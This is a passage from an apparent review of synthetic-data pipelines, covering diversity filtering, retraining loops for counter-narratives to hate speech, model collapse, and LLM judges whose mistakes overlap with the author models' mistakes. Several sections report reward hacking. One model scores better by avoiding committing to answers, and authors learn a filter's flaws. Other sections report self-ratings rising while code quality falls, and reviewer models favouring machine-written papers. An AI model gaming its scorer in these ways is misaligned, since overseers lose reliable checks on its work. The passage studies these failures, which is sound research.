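The simplest remedy is to remove near-copies before anyone reviews them. Finding them requires comparing meaning as well as words, since "Any source?" and "Do you have a link?" make the same point without sharing a word. Removing copies also shrinks the dataset. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that filtering for variety produced better classifiers only when enough training data was left. If the author model is inexpensive to run, generating more candidates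 can make up the loss.

A team can also set a quota for each category, so that easy types of candidate don't crowd out the others. *FaithLens* (2025), which describes a detector of claims that a source doesn't support, warns that filtering for correct labels and good explanations can leave data concentrated in a few tasks and error types. To prevent this, its method groups similar examples into clusters and ensures that the filtered data still covers the different types. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) suggests a related method for cases where several quality scores mostly measure the same thing, which is to convert the scores into independent dimensions and take the top examples from each.

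Quotas work only if each example is in the right category. Liu and colleagues kept equal numbers of sentence pairs that GPT-3 had intended as "follows", "neither" and "contradicts". After people labelled them, only 15% were contradictions, because GPT-3 often failed to write one. A quota should therefore apply to the labels people give, and the author should generate more examples for any label that falls short.

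Keeping some low-scoring candidates has more mixed support. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scored examples by their estimated usefulness for training, then compared sets of only top-scoring examples with sets that were half top-scoring and half random. The mixture did better in three of five tests on instruction-following data, and the top-scoring examples alone did better in the other two. The mixture also did better more often in a task about recognising names in text. A random half would take a lot of time if experts had to read it. A small random share would take less and could also serve as the sample for measuring recall.

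Loosening the threshold for everything isn't a reliable substitute. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that keeping 15% of web text instead of 10% gave better French and Spanish models, and that for Arabic, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20%. But in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models learned more from several passes through a small, strictly filtered set than from one pass through a larger, less filtered one.

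The most direct remedy is to score quality and variety separately. *H-MSAE* (2026) compared ways of choosing 50,000 training conversations. Random selection gave broad coverage but lower quality, and one existing method gave higher quality but narrower coverage. A method that weighted examples by quality but gave less and less credit for covering the same ground again did best on both. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) combines the two scores for a set of texts U as

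f(U) = λ · quality(U) + (1 − λ) · diversity(U),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much quality counts. Diversity belongs to the whole set, so the value of a candidate depends on what is already in it.

When the filter scores single replies with λ at 0.7, a generic reply with a quality of 0.9 that adds only 0.1 in variety scores 0.66. A more specific reply with a quality of 0.75 that adds 0.8 scores about 0.77 and is selected, though a filter for quality alone would have selected the generic one. A reply with a quality of only 0.55 that adds 1.0 would also beat the generic reply, with 0.69. Candidates should therefore have to reach a minimum quality before variety counts, or the filter will start to select poor replies just because they are different.

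## What happens when approved output retrains the author?

Text that experts have accepted and corrected can train a new version of the author. The new version should make fewer mistakes, but it also learns to produce the kinds of text that people and filters selected in earlier rounds, so a small loss of variety could grow with each round. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) ran such a loop for six months to collect counter-narratives.

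They started with 880 pairs of hateful messages and replies from 20 experts at two NGOs. The author was GPT-2 medium, as in 2020. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all the pairs approved so far, including the experts' 880.
2. Have it write new hateful messages with replies.
3. Have three trained students accept, edit or discard each pair until they have approved about 500.
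4. Add the approved pairs to the training data in their edited form.

The students acted as both reviewer and expert validator, and no filter screened the text before they saw it. Their two weeks of training included reading all the expert pairs, studying 100 pairs that an expert had edited, and discussing practice edits with an NGO operator. They also had to check any facts and statistics in the replies.

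One hateful message blamed Jews for the September 11 attacks. GPT-2 replied that it was unfair to blame Jews because Muslims had committed the attacks. The edited version changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists". Without that correction, retraining on the exchange would have taught the author model to defend one group by blaming another.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
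| Accepted untouched | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Accepted after editing | 35.8% | 34.0% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| Discarded | 62.7% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 39.0% |
| HTER | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Novelty | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Repetition rate | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Imbalance among targeted groups | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

After four rounds the dataset had 3,000 pairs, and the students' work had become much easier. In the first round they read 2.7 pairs for each one they approved, and by the fourth they read 1.6. HTER fell below the 0.4 limit in the third round. It also fell among edited pairs alone, from 0.46 to 0.33, so the improvement didn't come only from students leaving more pairs unedited.

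Some of the improvement may have come from the students, who had months to get used to GPT-2's style and perhaps grew more lenient. In the second round, the first in which the author had trained on machine-written pairs, the acceptance rate went from 37% to 36%. The later gains are too large to be chance, but nobody kept the first version of the author running for comparison, so we can't tell from the published figures how much came from a better author and how much from more practised or more forgiving students.

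Meanwhile, the data became less varied. The imbalance score, which is higher when some groups appear far more often than others, rose from 2.2 for the experts' pairs to 4.5 by the fourth round, when more than half of the new pairs were about Muslims. The pairs that needed no editing were shorter than the others, and the students found them somewhat stereotyped. One such reply was "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion." All of these unedited pairs went back into the training data as examples.

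Most of the repetition was in the hateful messages. Their repetition rate rose from 6.5 to 15.6, while the replies' rate rose from 2.4 to 5.7. A team that supplies its own hateful messages and uses the author only to generate replies should therefore avoid much of the repetition.

### Making the author varied again

In a second session, Fanton and colleagues tried four ways to reverse the narrowing. All four author models started from the same 3,000 pairs, and the students approved 500 new pairs from each, which brought the total to 5,000.

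- *Outside prompts.* The author replied to offensive statements from an existing collection, with the same number for each targeted group.
- *Group labels.* The marker at the start of each training pair named the targeted group, so the researchers could ask for pairs about that group.
- *Argument data.* The author first trained on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debate website.
- *Mix.* The last author combined all three.

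| Author | Untouched | Edited | HTER | Novelty | Repetition rate | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4, for comparison | 10.9% | 50.1% | 0.27 | 0.74 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Outside prompts | 5.1% | 53.1% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Group labels | 3.3% | 60.3% | 0.37 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Argument data | 6.4% | 56.1% | 0.31 | 0.73 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Mix | 4.2% | 66.2% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

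Imbalance fell to about 2.3 on average, close to the experts' level, and repetition fell too. The students had to edit more, since far fewer pairs were good enough to leave untouched, but they discarded only 30% of the mixed author's pairs, the lowest share in either session.

The Kialo argument data helped only when combined with counter-narratives. An author model trained on Kialo alone answered a call to kill all Jews by suggesting that they could convert to another religion instead, which argues against the message but is unfit to publish.

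The changes to the author may not fully explain these results, because the students saw only the first five pairs of each block of generated text, a rule meant to improve the balance between groups. Each new author also ran for just one round, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the variety would have lasted through four more rounds of retraining.

### Dialogues and replies to misinformation

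*Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to whole conversations. The researchers couldn't copy real ones, because anyone could search for the text and expose operators who usually work undercover, so two operators with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 fictional dialogues. The researchers then tried 19 ways of producing more. Seven joined existing pairs into dialogues, six paraphrased existing replies, and six generated everything with a language model. Three trained students edited the results, and the final dataset has 3,059 dialogues.

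For the last six methods, the researchers trained each author twice, once on expert dialogues alone and once with the edited dialogues from the first seven methods added.

| Author | Turns deleted, expert data only | Turns deleted, with edited data | HTER, expert data only | HTER, with edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 50% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| One T5 model | 77% | 34% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
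| Two T5 models talking to each other | 85% | 39% | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The edited data saved a great deal of work, but the authors in the table hadn't written it. It consisted of pairs from the 2021 dataset that had been joined and corrected, and there was much more of it than of the expert dialogues. The comparison therefore shows that more approved data helps, but provides little evidence about whether a model can keep learning from its own output. With the edited data, the T5 authors' raw output also became less repetitive, while DialoGPT's became slightly more repetitive. Training on approved data from another source may reduce the variety of an author's output less than training on its own output does.

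By 2023 a language model could follow instructions well enough to be the author without retraining. For *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation*, Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues (2023) took 1,838 claims and verdicts from the fact-checking website Full Fact. They prompted a model to rewrite each claim as a social media post, in one neutral and six emotional versions, and then to rewrite the verdict as a polite reply. Two annotators edited the results, giving 11,990 pairs. The claims needed hardly any changes (HTER was below 0.1), but the verdicts had an HTER of about 0.3, partly because they had to be true. In a separate test, writing from scratch took about three times as long as editing.

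Without retraining, an author can't get narrower from round to round or learn from corrections. The model kept opening its verdicts with phrases like "I understand your concern about", and the annotators kept removing them. Editing reduced the repetition rate of the emotional verdicts from 6.8 to 4.2. Retraining on the edited verdicts might have stopped the author from using these phrases, but it would have reinforced them if the annotators had left them in.

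### Why unfiltered output makes a model worse

Training a model on its own unfiltered output tends to degrade it over several rounds, a problem called *model collapse*. Part of the cause is that random samples can miss rare arguments, though they rarely miss common ones. If 1% of an author's replies use a certain argument, a random batch of 100 replies will not contain it 37% of the time. A new author that learns only from that batch is less likely to use the argument, so the next batch may not contain it either.

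Mistakes also accumulate, because each new author imitates the errors in its training data and adds some of its own. Sampling can narrow the text further. Fanton and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely words at every step, so each batch is a little more conventional than what its author would write without that exclusion. This probably explains part of the narrowing in their loop, and that part would have happened even if the students had been perfectly impartial.

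*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that training each new model only on synthetic data leads to collapse, while adding synthetic data to the original real data consistently avoids it. Fanton and colleagues kept all their earlier data, which should have protected their model from collapse. Even so, the experts' pairs made up only 29% of the training data by the end of the first session.

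*Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different things. In the extreme case, a model becomes useless. The paper also describes a "strong" version that, despite its name, is much milder. It is a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

Unfiltered retraining doesn't always do harm. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained a small language model on its own news summaries 15 times. Without a filter, its score stayed near its starting level. When they kept only the 12.5% of summaries most similar to human-written ones, the score rose for several rounds and then levelled off.

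### How good does the filter have to be?

A model can often write a good answer without being able to pick it out. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct values only 20% of the time. When it wrote 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the one it assigned the highest probability was that accurate only 19% of the time. Finding the good answers therefore required something other than the model's own ranking.

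Feng and colleagues also proved how good a filter must be in a simplified case, where a model learns to sort items into two classes from labels that another model wrote. Say a share p of the labels are wrong. The filter passes a share r of the correct ones (its recall) and a share f of the wrong ones (its false-pass rate). With unlimited data, the trained model is perfect if

p < 1 / (1 + f/r)

and wrong about everything if p is above that limit. Rearranging gives r(1 − p) > f·p, which means that more correct labels than wrong ones get through. In other words, the filter's precision must exceed 50%.

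By this formula, the 2020 classifier (recall 0.73, false-pass rate 0.26) could tolerate an author error rate of up to 74%. The limit is still 67% with the lower recall of 0.56 estimated from the operators' decisions. GPT-2 was well within both limits, since operators rejected 55% of its unfiltered pairs.

The proof doesn't show that the classifier is good enough to train a writer of counter-narratives. The model in the proof always picks the more common label, so a minority of errors does no harm. A language model also imitates the errors, so if 40% of its training replies are bad, many of its own replies will be too.

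In the eigenvalue experiment, the limit was too strict. Training on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the author. Training on answers that had passed a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers then weakened the check so that it passed every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model roughly matched the author when about 54% of wrong answers got through and only about a third of the training answers were correct. The formula would have let through no more than 25% of wrong answers. It may have been too strict because the wrong answers were wrong in different ways, so the model had no single error to learn.

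A model that writes better doesn't always filter better. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news summaries and used it as the author. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but filtering with it worked about as well as choosing at random. Filtering worked better when Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, perhaps because it tended to select ones that were easy to learn from. Many of the articles it chose from were also ones it hadn't trained on, so the selected data contained new information. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring a filter's r and f before using it, instead of assuming that a stronger model will filter well.

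### Where the improvement comes from

The filter can add information that the author lacks. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then filtered its output with classifiers trained on up to 60,000. After 40 rounds with the strongest filter, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. The filter's yes-or-no decisions alone had transferred much of the information from its training data to the generator. Filters trained on fewer images led to smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse.

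Several projects from 2026 got good results by using a check that doesn't depend on the author's opinion.

- In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model wrote its own problems and a program interpreter supplied the answers. The model's accuracy on a new exam roughly doubled.
- *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes a model that labels satellite images, starting from only six labelled ones. It went through eight generations of self-training, and its score from an outside verifier rose from 53.0 to 61.9. On a hidden test, the full method averaged 59.0, compared with 37.4 when the verifier didn't return any scores.

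An independent check can still miss important errors. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained code-writing models on programs the models had written, using 5,000 per round. They compared no filter, outside checks such as whether the code compiles, and the model's own ratings. With all three approaches, the models ended up worse than they started. The outside checks kept the code runnable, but code that runs can still give the wrong answer. Filtering by self-ratings worked well early on, but in the clearest failure the ratings rose while the code got worse.

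In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a small model improved at coding after training on output it had checked itself, but got worse after training on unfiltered output. The improvement seems to contradict Song and colleagues' experiment, but it came from building one training set, while the problem in their experiment developed over repeated rounds.

Even checking against the right answer may not be enough. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a solution that calculates 9 × 5 as 50 but still reaches the correct final answer, 45. A filter that checks only the answer would pass this solution, and the next model would learn from the faulty step. The paper's method recalculates every step instead.

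### A slightly biased filter, round after round

Suppose an author writes generic and specific replies, all acceptable, and the filter passes 60% of the generic ones and 50% of the specific ones. If the next author trains on the approved replies and reproduces their mix exactly, the ratio of generic to specific replies grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each round. If 20% of replies are generic at the start, a ratio of 0.25, then after one round the ratio is 0.30 and 23% are generic.

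The table shows the share of generic replies under three policies. The first trains each author only on the latest approved batch. The second keeps all the data, starting with 880 expert pairs and adding 500 approved pairs per round, roughly as Fanton and colleagues did. The third trains each author on equal amounts of approved output and expert data, 20% of which is always generic.

| After round | Latest batch only | Keep everything | Half expert data |
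|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 21% | 22% |
| 5 | 38% | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 61% | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 91% | 28% | 23% |

A bias that would be hard to notice in one round nearly eliminates specific replies after 20 rounds if the old data is thrown away. Keeping all the data slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the experts' share of the data keeps shrinking. If half the data comes from experts, the share of generic replies settles at 23.4%.

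The usual measurements wouldn't reveal the problem. The filter's precision is 100% throughout, because every reply is acceptable. Under the first policy, the pass rate rises from 52% to 59%, which looks like progress although no reply has improved. The same effect could partly explain the rising acceptance rates in Fanton and colleagues' loop.

Real filters are also biased about what is correct, and a biased filter can improve the data before making it worse. Yi and colleagues proved this for a simple statistical model. For example, an author might be estimating a number whose true value is 10, with a filter that favours values near 11. If the author starts at 7 and each round removes 30% of the distance to 11, its estimates are 7, 8.2, 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0. It is almost exactly right after four rounds, but the next round moves it to 10.3, and later rounds move it towards 11. In Yi and colleagues'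 model, a stricter filter changes how fast the author reaches its final estimate, but not what that estimate is.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when people repeatedly choose their favourite from a few candidates, as users of image generators do. If each new model trains only on the chosen items, the average rating rises towards the maximum, and everything rated below it gradually disappears.

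They tested this on small photographs from ten categories, with a filter that favoured images a classifier was confident about. The filter was not told to prefer any category, but some are easier to recognise, and the mix of categories became increasingly uneven. When two thirds of each training set was real photographs, the categories stayed roughly equal and the confidence scores still rose. Their proof that the model stays close to the real data requires the chosen items to make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, that is less than a quarter.

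These results assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on chosen items, an item with a large enough head start takes over, so different initial preferences can lead to different outcomes. With enough real data in every round, the outcome is the same wherever preferences start. The proof doesn't establish that a small amount is enough. In an author-reviewer pipeline, this is a reason to keep some expert writing that predates the author, since experts who read its output for months may come to accept its habits.

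### Training the author to please the filter

In Fanton and colleagues' loop, a person approved every pair that went back to the author. Another option is to train the author to maximize the filter's score. The author writes a reply, the filter scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually without anyone reading the replies. The author then learns the filter's mistakes along with its correct judgments.

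Suppose a filter passes 40% of ordinary replies but mistakenly passes every reply that contains the words "studies show". The author uses the phrase in 1% of its replies. If it retrains only on what the filter passes, the share rises to 2.5% after one round, 5.9% after two, and 50% after five. Experts can make the phrase rarer with each round instead if they accept replies containing it less than 40% as often as the other replies that pass.

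Without experts, then, repeated filtering is a slow way of optimising against the filter. Ferbach and colleagues make the connection exact. If people choose each item from a very large number of candidates, the probability of an item x after t rounds is proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)),

where p₀(x) is its original probability and r(x) is the rating that guides people's choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, has a solution of the same form. It rewards high ratings and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Each extra round of filtering has the same effect as making that penalty weaker.

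*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar argument with a scorer that favours long answers. Training can exploit this flaw by making a model wordier, selection by keeping the wordiest candidates, and prompt tuning by adding an instruction to elaborate.

Direct optimisation can make a model less accurate very quickly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an automatic score as its reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to score better by not committing to an answer. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but performance eventually got worse on all 16 types of task.

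Improving the filter helps only up to a point. Averaging several scoring models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the scoring model on new human judgments slows the problem, but each round helps less. A team that optimises against a filter therefore needs a steady supply of expert judgments that neither the author nor the filter has trained on. If the experts' acceptance rate starts to fall, the team should stop optimising, even if the filter's score is still rising.

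## Can one language model review another?

In new pipelines, the reviewer is usually another language model, or even the one that wrote the candidates. One advantage is that an LLM judge needs no training labels. The labels for the 2020 classifier took non-experts roughly 54 hours to produce.

An LLM judge can also give reasons. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a dataset for teaching AI agents which files and tools to give a helper agent when they delegate part of a job. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, carried them out and judged the results. It passed 2,871 of 4,413 attempts. The faults it found in the rest included wrong or incomplete work (895 attempts) and breaking the rules on protected files (129). A classifier like ALBERT would have given only a score. With reasons, a team can see what its author model does badly, and the author can use them to rewrite a rejected candidate.

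The drawback is that the judge may share the author's blind spots. *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LLMs Matches Large LLMs* (Gao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small model had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by both 3 and 5. It answered 90 instead of 315. Of the three other models that reviewed the answer, two gave it nearly full marks, and one of those commented that it contained no misstatement.

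### What shared mistakes do to the error rate

Suppose the author gets 20% of items wrong and the judge passes 90% of the correct ones. The judge might pass 10% of the wrong items if its errors are independent of the author's, or 50% if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items passed | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
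| Wrong items passed | 20 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Pass rate | 74% | 82% |
| Error rate among passed items | 2.7% | 12.2% |

The error rate among passed items is more than four times as high when the judge shares the author's mistakes. Sharing only 44% of them is enough for this if the judge passes all of those and 10% of the others.

When the judge misses the author model's mistakes, the pass rate goes up, which looks like a sign of a better author. Testing the judge on another model's text might not reveal the problem, because the judge may catch 90% of that model's mistakes.

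A better author can even produce worse data after filtering. If the author gets only 10% of items wrong but the judge passes half of those mistakes, 5.8% of the passed items are wrong, about twice the 2.7% from the weaker author with an independent judge.

A second judge has the same limitation. If its errors were independent of the other errors in the pipeline, it would reduce the 2.7% to 0.3%. If it missed the same kinds of errors as the first judge, it would pass most of the 100 wrong items again. This may be why the second judge in Chang and colleagues' study added so little.

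### How similar are models' mistakes?

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An existing measure called *error consistency* corrects for this:

k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

If the two models actually match on 94% of questions, k is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

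Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Earlier research had found that judges favour their own output, so some public rankings leave out the model acting as judge. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult exam questions, each in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to the models that resembled it more, with an average correlation of 0.84.

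Part of that correlation exists because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally weaker for the larger judges. The remaining correlation is probably because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so a wrong answer that matches its own looks right.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice form of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If the models did no better without the options, the judge must have accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama-3.1-70B's. The 50% in the example above is therefore plausible, at least for hard questions and models from 2024.

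Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Using a judge from another company may therefore help less as models improve. Similarity also matters if a model is trained on the judge's labels. In 12 pairings of a weaker labeller with a stronger student, the student gained more on tasks where the two differed more.

### Machine reviewers of machine-written papers

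Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of preference on whole research papers in *LLM-REVal*, whose latest version uses reviewer models from 2026. For each of 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, they had two DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the models predicted the results. To keep invented results from giving the machine-written papers an advantage, the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper.

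Three models then reviewed all the papers in a simulated conference, with rebuttals and second assessments. Papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

| Reviewer | Score, human papers | Score, machine papers | Accepted, human | Accepted, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

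All three reviewers gave the machine-written papers higher scores. The gap was larger for GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek models had written the papers. This suggests that the reviewers were responding more to features shared by text from many models than to the habits of their own model family.

Higher scores alone don't prove bias, since the machine-written papers might have been better. To check, people with graduate-level training compared the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had most favoured the machine-written paper, without knowing who wrote which. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. With so few judgements, this is weak evidence that the human papers were better. The test also covered only the most extreme cases, where the reviewers' scores were most likely to be off by chance.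 Still, if the large score gaps had reflected real differences in quality, people should have preferred the machine-written papers.

In a cleaner test, a model reworded parts of the human papers without changing their results. With 40% polishing, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, about as much as the machine-written papers' advantage over the human ones. Some of that increase may be a fair reward for clearer writing, but it makes an LLM judge a poor choice for deciding whether experts write better than the author model. An LLM judge could also give an expert's corrected version a lower score than the draft.

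The reviewers also gave lower scores to papers about the risks and failures of AI models. Li and colleagues matched each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The papers about risks and failures scored between 0.31 and 0.48 points lower, depending on the reviewer.

Low-scoring papers typically scored about 0.3 points higher after a model revised them in response to the reviews. Some of that rise is probably chance, because papers picked for their low scores tend to do better the next time anyway. For 22 papers, the researchers checked the 230 complaints that had disappeared from the second set of reviews. The revision had fixed 81 of them. Another 56 would have needed new experiments or figures, and the remaining 93 could have been fixed in the text but weren't, so about two thirds of the complaints disappeared without being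 fixed. If a pipeline rewrites each candidate until the judge stops objecting, some candidates may pass because the judge overlooked a problem that is still there.

### Two judges that agree

*From Procedures to Permissions* checked GLM-5.2's judgement of the delegated tasks by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the same criteria and 100 attempts drawn at random before filtering. The two models gave the same verdict on 91. The paper presents this comparison as a test of how much the choice of judge matters and as support for using an LLM filter, but it reports no human labels.

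Agreement of 91% is well above chance. GLM-5.2 passed 65% of all attempts, and two judges that each passed 65% at random would agree on about 55%. The models must be responding to many of the same features, but those features could reflect real quality or a shared misconception.

Every verdict is either pass or fail, so exactly one judge was right on each of the nine attempts where they disagreed. If both were right on the other 91, their average accuracy was 95.5%. Each attempt that both got wrong lowers that average by one point, so it is 85.5% with 10 shared mistakes and 65.5% with 30. The agreement rate is 91% in all three cases.

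A person could look for mistakes the judges share by checking a random sample of the 91 attempts on which they agreed. Settling the nine disagreements wouldn't help much, because the judges agree whenever they make the same mistake. If the person checked 30 of the 91 and found no mistakes, the share of mistakes among all 91 would probably be below 10%. The tests for replacing annotators also avoid the problem of shared mistakes by comparing the model with people.

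Models trained on the data GLM-5.2 selected did better than models trained on a random selection, which is some evidence that its filter was useful. But a filter only has to be better than chance to pass this test, so it can pass and still let through many mistakes.

### Dividing the work among several models

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce shared mistakes by using five small models from different developers. For each new item, they picked one model at random as the generator and others as reviewers. The reviewers scored the response from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including correctness and clarity.

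- If the average was below 8, the item was rejected.
- If the average was at least 8 and the reviewers roughly agreed (a standard deviation of at most 1.5), the item passed.
- If the average was at least 8 but they disagreed more than that, a model that had neither written nor reviewed the item scored it again. This *adjudicator* could see the reviewers' comments, and its score decided.

The wrong sum shows how this works. The reviewers' average scores were 9.8, 9.7 and 4.5. The overall average was exactly 8, but the standard deviation was 2.5, so the item went to the adjudicator, which gave it 4.5 and rejected it. The system caught the error only because one reviewer had noticed it. If all three had given high marks, the item would have passed without a second look. (A pipeline could also send such disagreements to an expert instead of another model.)

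The researchers trained two models on the resulting data and compared them with models trained on the original datasets or on data from a single larger model. The table shows scores averaged over ten benchmarks and three starting datasets.

| Source of the training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Five small models with review | 61.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.2 | 51.5 |
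| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.4 | 52.1 |

On average, the small models' data matched the large models' data for Llama and clearly beat it for Qwen, but results varied widely between tests. On competition mathematics, the Qwen model scored about 56% after training on the 72B model's data and 41% after training on the small models' data. On general knowledge, it scored 37% with the 72B model's data and 65% with the small models' data. Gao and colleagues also ran five rounds of data generation and reported the best one, so their results look somewhat better than those of a typical round.

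The reviewing's share of the gain is harder to determine. A single small model as reviewer was hardly better than no reviewer, while the full system did better than both. Replacing the adjudicator with a majority vote lowered the score by 0.73 points. In another comparison, models trained on the data averaged 59.5 when the five models producing it swapped roles at random, 52.1 when one model did everything, and 48.6 when each of the five kept a fixed role. Having different models review one another therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce the gain. Random roles also mean that five models write the data instead of one, and the extra variety could explain much of the improvement.

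No person checked how many of the items that passed were correct. Qwen2.5-72B gave high scores to 87% of them, but this again measures only agreement between models.

In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate system for answering pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, and did test it with people. They first had five political science students compare replies written with different rhetorical techniques and styles. The best combinations for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and likelihood of being shared became the starting points for three author models.

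Each author then went through up to 25 rounds of revision. In each round, it wrote a reply, and 18 judges imitating real pro-Russian users of the social network X commented on the reply and scored it from 0 to 100. Another model condensed the comments into five good points and five bad ones for each goal, and a further model used these to rewrite the author's instructions. The researchers chose hostile judges, reasoning that a reply these judges found persuasive would also work on people with weaker views.

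To check the judges' scores, two of the students compared 360 pairs of replies. Their choices matched the scores only for persuasiveness, and only when the score gap was large. The students complained of unnatural phrasing, grammatical errors, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis. They noticed these faults straight away, but repeated rounds of scoring by eighteen judges had not removed them. The judges all ran on the same model as the author, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they may have shared the same blind spots despite their different personalities.

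The researchers then gave the refined author added instructions about natural and coherent writing. In a new test, the students now preferred its replies to the original author's 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the goal. Kronfeld and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges' feedback improved the replies. But the original author didn't have the added instructions, so the students' own complaints may account for much of the improvement. A fair test would have given both authors those instructions.

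In a final simulation, the imitation users rated how persuasive the pro-Russian claims were. The claims averaged 91 without a reply, 57 with a reply from a language model alone, and 50 with a refined reply. The researchers ran this test on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the replies had been refined to suit these same imitation users. The researchers did not compare the system with other counter-narrative generators, measure its effect on real readers, or check whether the replies were true.

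### When judging is the hard part

All these designs rely on the assumption that a model can recognise good work if it has the right instructions or enough other models to work with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this assumption on AI safety research proposals, which have no answer key.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, four researchers to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The discussions were necessary because the researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Some disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and others from one researcher misreading the proposal.

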